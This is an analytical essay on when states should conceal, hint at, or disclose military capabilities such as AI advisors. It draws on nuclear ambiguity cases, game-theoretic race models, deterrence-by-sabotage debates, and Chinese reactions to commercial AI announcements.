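Israel has never officially confirmed or denied that it has nuclear weapons. *Baliga and Sjostrom on strategic ambiguity and arms proliferation* (2008), a note on a seminar at Columbia University, calls this case especially puzzling because most observers believe the weapons exist, and the usual logic of deterrence suggests that Israel should advertise them. Baliga and Sjöström quote a press explanation that ambiguity deters attackers, while an open declaration could bring sanctions or start a regional arms race. A North Korean deputy foreign minister similarly told visiting American scientists that Washington might act against his country if they reported back that it already had nuclear weapons.

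Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s but not in the late 1990s, and its leader, Saddam Hussein, seems to have encouraged doubt about whether it had them in both periods. According to a 2006 study by Woods and colleagues, which Baliga and Sjöström cite, he told his inner circle that the weapons were gone but rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt, because he thought his enemies would then attack. After his capture, he told an FBI interviewer that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would respond if he refused inspections. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles.

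Israel and Iraq faced very different audiences. The United States, the one power that could easily have punished Israel for its programme, chose to tolerate it. Israel's hostile neighbours had good reason to think its arsenal was real and could not hope to destroy it. Iraq had to impress Iran without alarming the United States, which could overthrow its government and wanted to. Many in Washington also feared that Saddam would give weapons to terrorists, the trait that defines the crazy type in the model. The attacks of September 2001 strengthened that fear and made suspicion of his weapons a reason to attack him.

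*Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a similar problem, in which a country faces one adversary inclined to attack if it is weak and another inclined to attack pre-emptively if it is developing a strong military. Whether ambiguity is stable depends on how hawkish the adversaries are and how accurate their intelligence is. In the valley, suppose a second neighbour will strike if its suspicion of the leading state rises above 0.75. Peace then holds if both neighbours share any level of suspicion between 0.6 and 0.75. If the second neighbour grows more fearful and its limit falls to 0.5, no shared level of suspicion will deter the first neighbour without provoking the second.

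The evidence about Saddam's motives is suggestive but incomplete. He gave his account as a prisoner and had reasons to present his past decisions as sensible. His fear that inspectors were spying for a coup would also explain much of the obstruction, even if he had no wish to deter Iran. Iraq did try to end the ambiguity before the invasion. It readmitted inspectors in November 2002 and declared the next month that it had no banned weapons, but years of evasion had made the declaration hard to believe, and Washington rejected it.

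It is hard to know what Israel's nuclear ambiguity achieved, since nobody can count the attacks it prevented. Egypt and Syria attacked in 1973, when suspicion of the nuclear programme was already widespread, and Iraq fired missiles at Israeli cities in 1991. Egypt and Syria were mainly trying to recover territory that Israel had occupied, so the suspected weapons may still have discouraged a worse attack. The 1973 war doesn't show that an open declaration would have deterred them better.

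### What a rival assumes when it cannot see

The American fear of Iraqi weapons was a false alarm, and AI progress could cause more false alarms. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, which requires each state to notice when another is getting close. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states often won't notice. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a rush to superintelligence. Or it might miss a new model design that doesn't need an unusual number of chips. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025, and its developers had needed much less infrastructure than their American competitors.

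A rival need not be very suspicious for such a mistake to cause an attack. Suppose the rival sees a 20 percent chance that the leading state will soon have a decisive advantage and use it aggressively, and will attack if that estimate passes 28 percent. It then discovers a large new data centre. A state with such plans would build one 90 percent of the time, and a state without them would build one 50 percent of the time for ordinary business. The rival's estimate rises to 31 percent, so it attacks, even though it thinks the data centre is probably harmless.

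AI Frontiers also describes a spiral in which each side fears that the other believes it is close to success, and both feel pressure to attack first. More spying might correct these misjudgments, but the spies could also steal the technology. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that the thresholds for sabotage are unclear and impossible to monitor. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the common assumption that great powers will recognise the critical threshold before a rival reaches superintelligence.

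These criticisms apply more strongly to AI advisors than to superintelligence, because much of an advisor's value comes from data and trust, which satellites can't detect. An advisor may also need far less computing power than a superintelligence project, so counting chips would reveal even less about it.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence and that their proposals for inspection and dialogue would reduce it. This fairly answers the charge that deterrence by sabotage creates the problem, but the problem remains until states agree to the inspections. They add that ambiguity can be an asset. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying where the line is, and no rival seems eager to test it. Delaney, in *Crucial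 Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, similarly argues that NATO deters Russian aircraft without having specified exactly which incursion would lead it to shoot one down.

In both examples, the uncertainty is about what a state would do. Nobody doubts that the United States has nuclear weapons or that NATO can shoot down a jet. With an AI advisor, the rival doesn't know whether the capability exists. The success of vague threats by well-armed states is therefore weak evidence that this kind of uncertainty would also work.

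### When concealment fails

The threat of sabotage gives a leading state reason to hide its progress. Delaney suggests that Washington might do best not to race, at least visibly, if it expected China to sabotage its projects and expected to back down itself. According to AI Frontiers, a state might also spread false information to make its programme look less advanced, which would be destabilising if the other side saw through it.

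A government may not know whether its concealment has worked. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* notes that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that came to light in 2023, had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before anyone noticed. If the valley rival has secretly read the exercise records and fixed enough weaknesses to restore even odds, the leading state may cause a war by basing its demands on an advantage it no longer has.

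If news of the advisor leaks to the public, the leading state doesn't choose when, and the timing matters a great deal. News of a half-finished advisor can give the rival a motive to strike before the advisor is ready. News of a finished one might prevent an ultimatum if it arrives early enough, but once the rival's ministers have staked their reputation on the ultimatum, they may prefer war to the humiliation of withdrawing it. A leaked document may also explain how the advisors work, so the leading state gives away technical information, as it would under full disclosure, without having prepared any assurances about its intentions.

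The rival may then view the earlier silence with more hostility than the leading state expects. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that what one culture accepts as strategic ambiguity can look like deception to another. If a campaign of false stories were exposed, it would look like deception to anyone and make the leading state's later promises of restraint harder to believe.

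Even perfect concealment has a drawback once the advisors are ready, because a rival that suspects nothing may issue an ultimatum it would avoid if it were suspicious. A government that wanted to avoid war would want to let some suspicion grow before the rival committed itself.

### Races in which knowledge raises the danger

There is also a theoretical case that rivals are safer when they know less about each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 succeeds 70 percent of the time and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and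 a competitor's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams.

The disaster here results from unsafe development. No team can attack another, so the model does not estimate the risk of war. Its formulas give these chances of a disaster for two teams.

| Enmity and range of capability | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
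| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In both rows, the race is safest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. When teams know both capabilities, the leader cuts safety if the other team is close behind. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only if it is weak, so a reckless winner emerges only when both teams are weak. In the first row, two weak teams are less common than a close race, so knowing the competitor's capability adds to the danger. In the second row, the range of capability is smaller and weak teams are common, and sharing the information makes the race safer. These results are more mixed than the paper's abstract, which states without qualification that more knowledge means more danger.

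Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck to the race in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their model, the state with the higher score usually wins, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how often. A lead of 0.1 wins about 52 percent of the time if decisiveness is 1, 65 percent if it is 6 and 88 percent if it is 20. When the states know both capabilities, they compete less if the gap is wide, but both cut corners if it is narrow. In their simulation, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge until decisiveness reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that. They expect decisiveness to be low in early research and high near the end, so openness would help most at the beginning.

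Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with past races. The Soviet Union publicly launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States, which was close behind, sped up its own programme and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa hid its nuclear programme, assembled its first weapon in 1979 and set off no race. The cases fit the model but barely test it, because South Africa's neighbours had little ability to start a nuclear race whatever they knew. In the late 1950s, unproven Soviet boasts about missiles led Washington to fear that it was behind and to build quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible disclosure might have prevented that build-up, although a bluffing government has an obvious reason not to disclose.

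The most useful lesson for the valley is that the effect of a demonstration depends on the size of the gap it reveals. If the rival learns that it is only slightly behind, it may rush its own advisors into service, and the leading state may do the same to stay ahead. Badly tested advisors could then cause a war by making one state overestimate its odds.

A wide gap is harder to interpret. In these models, a state that learns it is far behind can only slow down or give up, which makes the race safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a rival may attack to prevent a shift in power, but they set that possibility aside. The valley rival has an army, and if the leading state's advisors aren't ready yet, the same news could persuade the rival to attack while the odds are still even.

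## When each policy lowers the risk of war

News that a government's AI advisors will be ready next year can lead a rival to attack, while news that they are already finished can lead it to back down. The government therefore has to ask first whether its advantage is still growing. It also needs to know whether the rival underestimates that advantage, how much sensitive information a demonstration would leak, and how much the rival would lose by attacking.

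Governments may find even the first question hard to answer. In an economic model from RAND, a lead in AI can reinforce itself, because better technology leads to wider use, and the leader learns from that use how to improve the technology. An army that thinks its AI advisors are finished may find that they keep improving as its officers use them.

The rival's estimate can also be too high or too low. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes a cycle in which people first expect more from a technology than it delivers and later trust it less than they should. The article is mainly about how armed forces see their own systems, but a rival could make the same mistakes about another state's. During the early enthusiasm, the rival may back down because of advisors that don't work yet, and a demonstration would only correct its mistake. The leading state has more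 reason to demonstrate its advisors later, when the rival has become too sceptical.

### Four situations in the valley

Suppose that the advantage is real or soon will be, and that the rival initially puts the chance of this at 30 percent. Concealment leaves that estimate unchanged. Ambiguity raises it to somewhere between 40 and 80 percent, with every value equally likely. A sealed forecast succeeds 80 percent of the time, and success raises the estimate to 63 percent. Full disclosure raises it to 100 percent. A convinced rival splits the gains from peace equally with the leading state. The safest policy is the one with the lowest risk of war among those that give the leading state at least the 0.7 it expects from hiding finished advisors and fighting. If two policies are equally safe, the one that leaks less is better.

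**A mature advantage that is hard to counter.** The advisors work, mostly by exploiting the tendency of the rival's junior officers to wait for orders, which would take years to change. If full disclosure lowers the leading state's chance of winning by only 0.02, that state gets 0.78 and there is no war. A sealed forecast would fail one time in five, leading to war. The rival gives way only if its estimate reaches 0.6. Ambiguity leaves the estimate below that level half the time, and concealment always does. Full disclosure is therefore the safest policy. If the rival's estimate were already above 0.6, however, silence would keep the peace without any leakage. The result also depends on the equal split, because the leading state can't accept any leakage if the rival sets the terms.

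**A mature advantage that is easy to counter.** Here the advisors exploit habits that the rival could drop within a week, so opening the exercise records would again leave the leading state with only 0.65, less than it expects from fighting. A sealed forecast that leaks 0.03 gives the leading state 0.77 if the forecast succeeds and a war worth 0.67 if it fails, for an average of 0.75. The forecast is the safest policy the leading state would accept, as long as it leaks no more than 0.08. Above that, the leading state does better by hiding its advantage and fighting.

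Lindsey shows how general this last danger is. In his model, one state knows how good its less obvious plan of attack is and can freely prove it. If it does, the two sides settle. Otherwise, its opponent has to guess which plan to defend against, and the state may gain more from a wrong guess than from a settlement. Weak and strong states both have this motive, so a willingness to fight doesn't prove strength.

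War can follow even when a rival overestimates the leading state. In 1943 the Allies tricked Germany into believing that they had a large army in the eastern Mediterranean ready to attack Greece, and Germany moved forces away from Sicily, the real target. A rival that thinks the AI advisors have a plan they don't have might likewise defend the wrong place. It would concede more than before out of fear, but perhaps not enough to make the leading state give up an easy victory.

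**A growing advantage and a rival that loses little by striking.** The odds in a war are even this year and will favour the leading state next year. If the two sides divide the valley equally for now, the rival strikes once it thinks the chance of this shift is above about 0.37. Full disclosure makes a strike certain. So does ambiguity, because the hints that would have deterred the rival half the time now always raise its estimate above that threshold. A successful sealed forecast from a prototype has the same effect. Concealment is safest, although it can fail, and the leading state should demonstrate the advisors as soon as they work. If the rival believed that the leading state would show restraint, this result would reverse, because the leading state could then develop its advisors openly.

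**A growing advantage when war is costly.** Now suppose that any war would cost the rival 0.5. A strike at even odds then has an expected value of zero, so the rival waits even if it is certain that the advisors are coming. The higher cost also makes it more cautious next year, when it gives way if it thinks the chance that it faces the advisors is above one in three. Ambiguity always puts its estimate above that level without leaking information. Full disclosure would prevent war equally well but would give the rival a year to prepare countermeasures. Concealment would leave its estimate at 0.3, just low enough for it to make the low offer next year and cause a war.

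| Situation | Full disclosure | Sealed forecast | Ambiguity | Concealment | Safest policy | What would reverse the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mature, hard to counter | 0% | 20% | 50% | 100% | Full disclosure | The rival already believes in the advantage |
| Mature, easy to counter | 0%, but the leading state refuses | 20% | 50% | 100% | Partial demonstration | Even a sealed forecast leaks more than 0.08 |
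| Growing, cheap to strike | 100% | At least 80% | 100% | 46% before the advisors are ready | Concealment, then a demonstration | The rival believes promises of restraint |
| Growing, costly to strike | 0% | 20% | 0% | 100% | Ambiguity | The rival fears for its survival |

The percentages are chances of war when the advantage is real, and they depend on the invented numbers. The order of the policies is more robust in the first two rows than in the last two. If the rival in the fourth row expected the leading state to threaten its survival later, it would accept a war costing far more than 0.5, and hints would be as dangerous as in the third row. The AI advisors could create that fear. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that AI could help track mobile missile launchers and missile submarines, which nuclear powers rely on to retaliate after an attack. A rival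 that thought the leading state could find its submarines would no longer feel safe waiting.

### How long the secret would last

The 46 percent in the third row comes from the risk of discovery. If the rival has a 5 percent chance of discovering the programme each month, the programme stays secret for a year with probability 0.95¹², or 0.54. If discovery always leads to a strike, a plan to hide the programme until the advisors are ready in a year therefore has a 46 percent chance of ending in a strike.

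| Monthly chance of discovery | Time until the advisors are ready | Chance that the plan fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 months | 11% |
| 5% | 9 months | 37% |
| 5% | 12 months | 46% |
| 5% | 24 months | 71% |

The second row also applies to a one-year programme if the rival needs three months to prepare an attack, since a discovery in the last three months would leave it too little time. Some danger remains after the advisors are finished. If the leading state can then use only a sealed forecast, which fails one time in five, the total risk of war over the year rises to about 57 percent.

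Open development with promises of restraint would be safer than hiding if it kept the chance of a strike below 46 percent. That is a low standard for the promises to meet, and hiding also makes later assurances harder to believe if the secret comes out.

The monthly chance of discovery is unlikely to stay constant. It might be small while a few researchers work on a prototype and much larger once the army builds a data centre and starts training officers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to verify international AI agreements, finds that a facility with the computing power of 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would be difficult to hide, though inspectors couldn't rule one out completely. Researchers can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced to the company that owns them, and probably much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. An AI advisor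 might need far fewer chips than such a facility, so its staff and exercises may be more likely than its chips to reveal it.

Some secrets last much longer. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) studies when a state should use a secret way into an adversary's computers. It defines "persistence" as the chance that an unused secret still works in the next period. Over three years, others independently found only 3 to 5 percent of the hundreds of security flaws in two web browsers. By comparison, if the rival in the valley had a 5 percent chance of discovering the programme each month, it would have an 84 percent chance of doing so over three years. The browser figures probably understate the risk of discovery for a military programme, because its buildings and budget can reveal it, while a software flaw has neither.

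Their model extends an argument that Axelrod (1979), in *The rational timing of surprise*, made about double agents, cracked codes and new weapons. Using such a resource risks exposing it, so its owner has to decide whether to save it for something more important. In a numerical example from the later paper, the stakes each year are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, and using the secret halves its chance of surviving the year. Future gains lose a tenth of their value per year. If an unused secret is certain to survive, its owner should wait for stakes of at least 4. If an unused secret has only a 54% chance of surviving each year, its owner should use it for any stakes above 1.

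A leading state with finished advisors shouldn't save them for a great crisis, because the secret may get out before then. Demonstrating the advisors is one way to use the secret while it lasts. But discovery does less harm once the advisors are finished than during development, because it can also deter the rival.

### Revealing in a crisis

Most research on selective disclosure is about long peacetime competitions. Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu (2024), in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a CSIS study, ask instead when a state should reveal a secret capability during a crisis. They built a formal model of a zero-sum competition between an aggressor and a defender, in which each tries to learn about the other's strength and intentions. They describe the model in words, without payoffs or equations, so it is hard to tell which assumptions produce the results.

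In the model, revealing makes sense in three situations. In one, called "reveal to substitute", a state is much stronger than a rival that doesn't know this, and a demonstration replaces a more dangerous show of force. The rival has to notice the demonstration and interpret it correctly, so Jensen and colleagues recommend accompanying it with diplomacy and other messages that the rival's intelligence services will pick up. This situation closely matches the mature advantage in the valley.

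A state can "reveal to reduce risk" when the two sides are about equally strong and the rival is gambling, perhaps because its leaders are in trouble at home and hope a success abroad will save them. The demonstration is meant to make the gamble look worse and give both sides time to negotiate. But leaders in this position are also the hardest to persuade. If the valley rival's ministers saw an extra gain of 0.2 in keeping 0.6 of the valley, because it would save their careers, they would make the low offer unless they put the chance that the advantage was real above about 0.71. A correct sealed forecast brings them only to 0.63, so it would no longer stop them.

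The third situation, "reveal to compensate", arises when a distant war makes a state look weak. Russia's losses in Ukraine led NATO governments to lower their estimate of its army, so Jensen and colleagues expect Moscow to be more likely than Washington to show off new weapons in the coming years. In the valley, suppose the rival's estimate falls from 0.65 to 0.5 after the leading state's equipment performs badly in someone else's war. Evidence only 1.5 times as likely to come from a strong state as from a weak one would raise it to 0.6. But a state with no secret capability has just as much reason to stage a demonstration after a defeat, and a careful rival will take that into account.

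The study's main cases are hypothetical. In one, China surrounds Taiwan with ships and aircraft, and the United States considers showing a new capability instead of sending aircraft carriers. In another, a Chinese carrier group confronts the Philippines in the South China Sea, and Beijing considers testing a new missile. These scenarios explain the model clearly but can't test it. The evidence from current events is also indirect. Social media accounts probably linked to the Chinese Communist Party pointed out that a Houthi missile fired at Israel had passed several American destroyers and a French frigate. Jensen and colleagues interpret these posts as an attempt by Beijing to make the United States look weak without revealing any Chinese capability.

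### The case for revealing earlier

Writers on long-term competition would in many cases reveal capabilities sooner. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that the American military should make the most of its forces in peacetime as well as in war, partly by choosing what to reveal and what to conceal. Green and Long's conditions indicate which capabilities a state can safely reveal.

A state with AI advisors benefits greatly from an early demonstration, because the rival has time to check it. A crisis may leave time for only one sealed forecast, but the leading state could submit several over two years of ordinary manoeuvres. Two correct forecasts in a row would raise the rival's estimate from 0.3 to about 0.87, which would be enough to deter even ministers who are gambling to save their careers.

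The main argument for waiting is that the rival may need a long time to develop countermeasures. If it needs five years to train more independent officers, it can't do so during a month-long crisis, but it can if the leading state exposes the weakness five years early. Waiting doesn't protect a weakness that the rival can fix overnight. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that revealing a weapon too soon lets the adversary copy or counter it, while revealing it too late wastes the chance to influence the competition.

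If the advisor is finished, revealing it early, in peacetime, seems better than waiting for a crisis, as long as the demonstration shows results and hides the method. The leading state keeps most of its military advantage, and the rival can adjust its demands before making them public. If the advisor is unfinished and the rival can strike with little loss to itself, neither peacetime nor a crisis is a good time to reveal it.

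### Showing the evidence in private

A demonstration doesn't have to be public. Lindsey gives the example of Munfordville, Kentucky, where about 1,200 Union soldiers guarded a railway bridge during the American Civil War. In September 1862 Confederate forces demanded their surrender, attacked and lost, then demanded it again. The Union commander, John Wilder, thought the Confederates were bluffing about having a larger army nearby. Then the Confederate general Braxton Bragg arrived with about 24,000 men. Wilder still wouldn't surrender without proof, so a Confederate general let him ride along the lines and count the guns. Wilder then surrendered, and both sides avoided another battle.

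At the siege of Fort Niagara in 1759, the British let the French commander meet captured officers from the force that had tried to relieve him. In 1887 the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, showed the Russian ambassador his secret treaty with Austria to win a negotiation. In all three cases, the other side could easily understand the evidence but do little with it. Wilder could count guns, but he couldn't bring in another army. A rival that has questioned an AI advisor, however, can go home and move its brigades, so these cases best fit an advantage that is hard to counter.

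Privacy can make it easier for a government to give way. *Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki 2007) models a crisis in which the leaders on both sides have a domestic audience. Public threats are more credible, because a leader who backs down from one suffers at home. But a private threat can be just as effective, since secrecy protects the leader who gives in. Private evidence could work the same way in the valley. The ministers who would fight rather than surrender openly could see full proof of the advantage and still concede, because they could present the deal at home as a compromise.

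Showing evidence privately could also help a leading state that has two neighbours, if the second would strike before public suspicion was high enough to deter the first. Showing it only to the first could keep the peace until the first told the second. But private evidence can't reassure the leading state's allies, and the rival's ministers may struggle to explain a large concession to a parliament that hasn't seen the evidence.

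Governments seem to pay attention to private messages. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (2018) draws on more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958 to 1963. It finds that material actions shaped officials' perceptions more than diplomacy did, and that private messages were a more precise channel than public statements. This gives some support to private demonstrations, because a test that the rival can watch is closer to an action than to a message.

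States can also send signals through operations they never acknowledge. Carson and Yarhi-Milo (2017), in *Covert Communication*, studied secret Soviet and American aid to armed groups in Angola and Afghanistan. They found that adversaries and local allies noticed the aid and took it as evidence of resolve, because the sponsor had spent resources it couldn't recover and had risked both a stronger response from the other side and political trouble at home.

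O'Rourke (2017), in *Article Review 76*, finds the argument persuasive but notes that covert action usually involves less of all three than open intervention, so an adversary might take it as a sign of weakness. She counted 66 covert American attempts to change a foreign government during the Cold War and only 6 open ones. In most of the countries, the stakes were too low for Washington to send troops.

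This objection matters less for a demonstration of skill. The aid to Angola showed how much a government was willing to risk, while a correct forecast is evidence of what the advisors can do, even if making it was secret and involved little risk. But the rival has to know who is sending the signal. If the leading state secretly used its advisors to defeat a smuggling ring on the border, the rival might blame bad luck or an informer. Handing a forecast to the rival's ambassador in a sealed envelope would make the source clearer.

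### When companies do the revealing

All these choices require a government to control the evidence. If private companies build the AI models behind the advisors, the companies also decide when to launch products and which results to publish. Their release dates depend on customers and competitors, so a launch may come at a terrible time in a border dispute.

China's reaction to Claude Mythos Preview is an example of what can follow. ChinaTalk found that few Chinese observers loudly doubted Anthropic's April 2026 claims about the model. Citing unnamed sources, The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* reports that by August, officials in Beijing feared the model could become an offensive weapon and questioned why Anthropic denied China access. The officials were also preparing possible responses in case Washington acted against Chinese AI companies.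 *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, publicly named Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to Chinese infrastructure.

A company's announcement, made for other purposes, thus reached the top of a rival's security services. The officials were worried about hacking, not strategic advice, and Chen may have had his own reasons to emphasise a foreign threat shortly before a summit. Still, Beijing took the claims seriously without official access to the model.

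Companies can also influence what a rival believes about intentions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in September that called for slower AI development and cooperation with China, but also for continued limits on selling it advanced chips. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry accused him of "fearmongering", and that the state-run Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook. Amodei doesn't speak for the American government, but a rival may not make that distinction. In the valley, a rival that is certain the advisors are coming strikes if it puts the chance of aggressive intentions above 0.37. A hostile statement from the company that builds the advisors could raise that estimate from 0.3 to 0.4, whatever the government had promised.

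Commercial publicity is the greatest threat to concealment. If the company announces new results every three months, and each announcement has a 15 percent chance of alerting the rival to the military programme, the secret has a 0.52 chance of surviving a year of announcements. With only the 5 percent monthly risk from other sources, the chance that it lasts the year is 0.54; adding the announcements lowers this to 0.28. Accidents add to the danger, as when Anthropic mistakenly released more than 500,000 lines of code from Claude Code, its programming tool, in March 2026.

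Selling access also exposes a model to distillation. In September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the American cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models, KPBS reports. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless. A government could limit sales, as Washington did when it suspended foreign nationals' access to Mythos, but that would reduce the revenue that helps its companies stay ahead. President Trump said in July that he had to be careful in both directions, because he didn't want restrictions to leave the United States behind China.

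A government has more control over the parts of an advisor that companies don't own, such as its intelligence on the rival, its exercise records and its officers' experience with the system. If it keeps those secret while the company advertises the underlying model, the rival can see that a strong advisor is possible but can't tell whether the army has one. That would suit a leading state whose rival would lose too much from a war. If the rival could attack with little loss, the state would also need the company to keep quiet, and would have to persuade it to give up publicity that competing companies were still getting.
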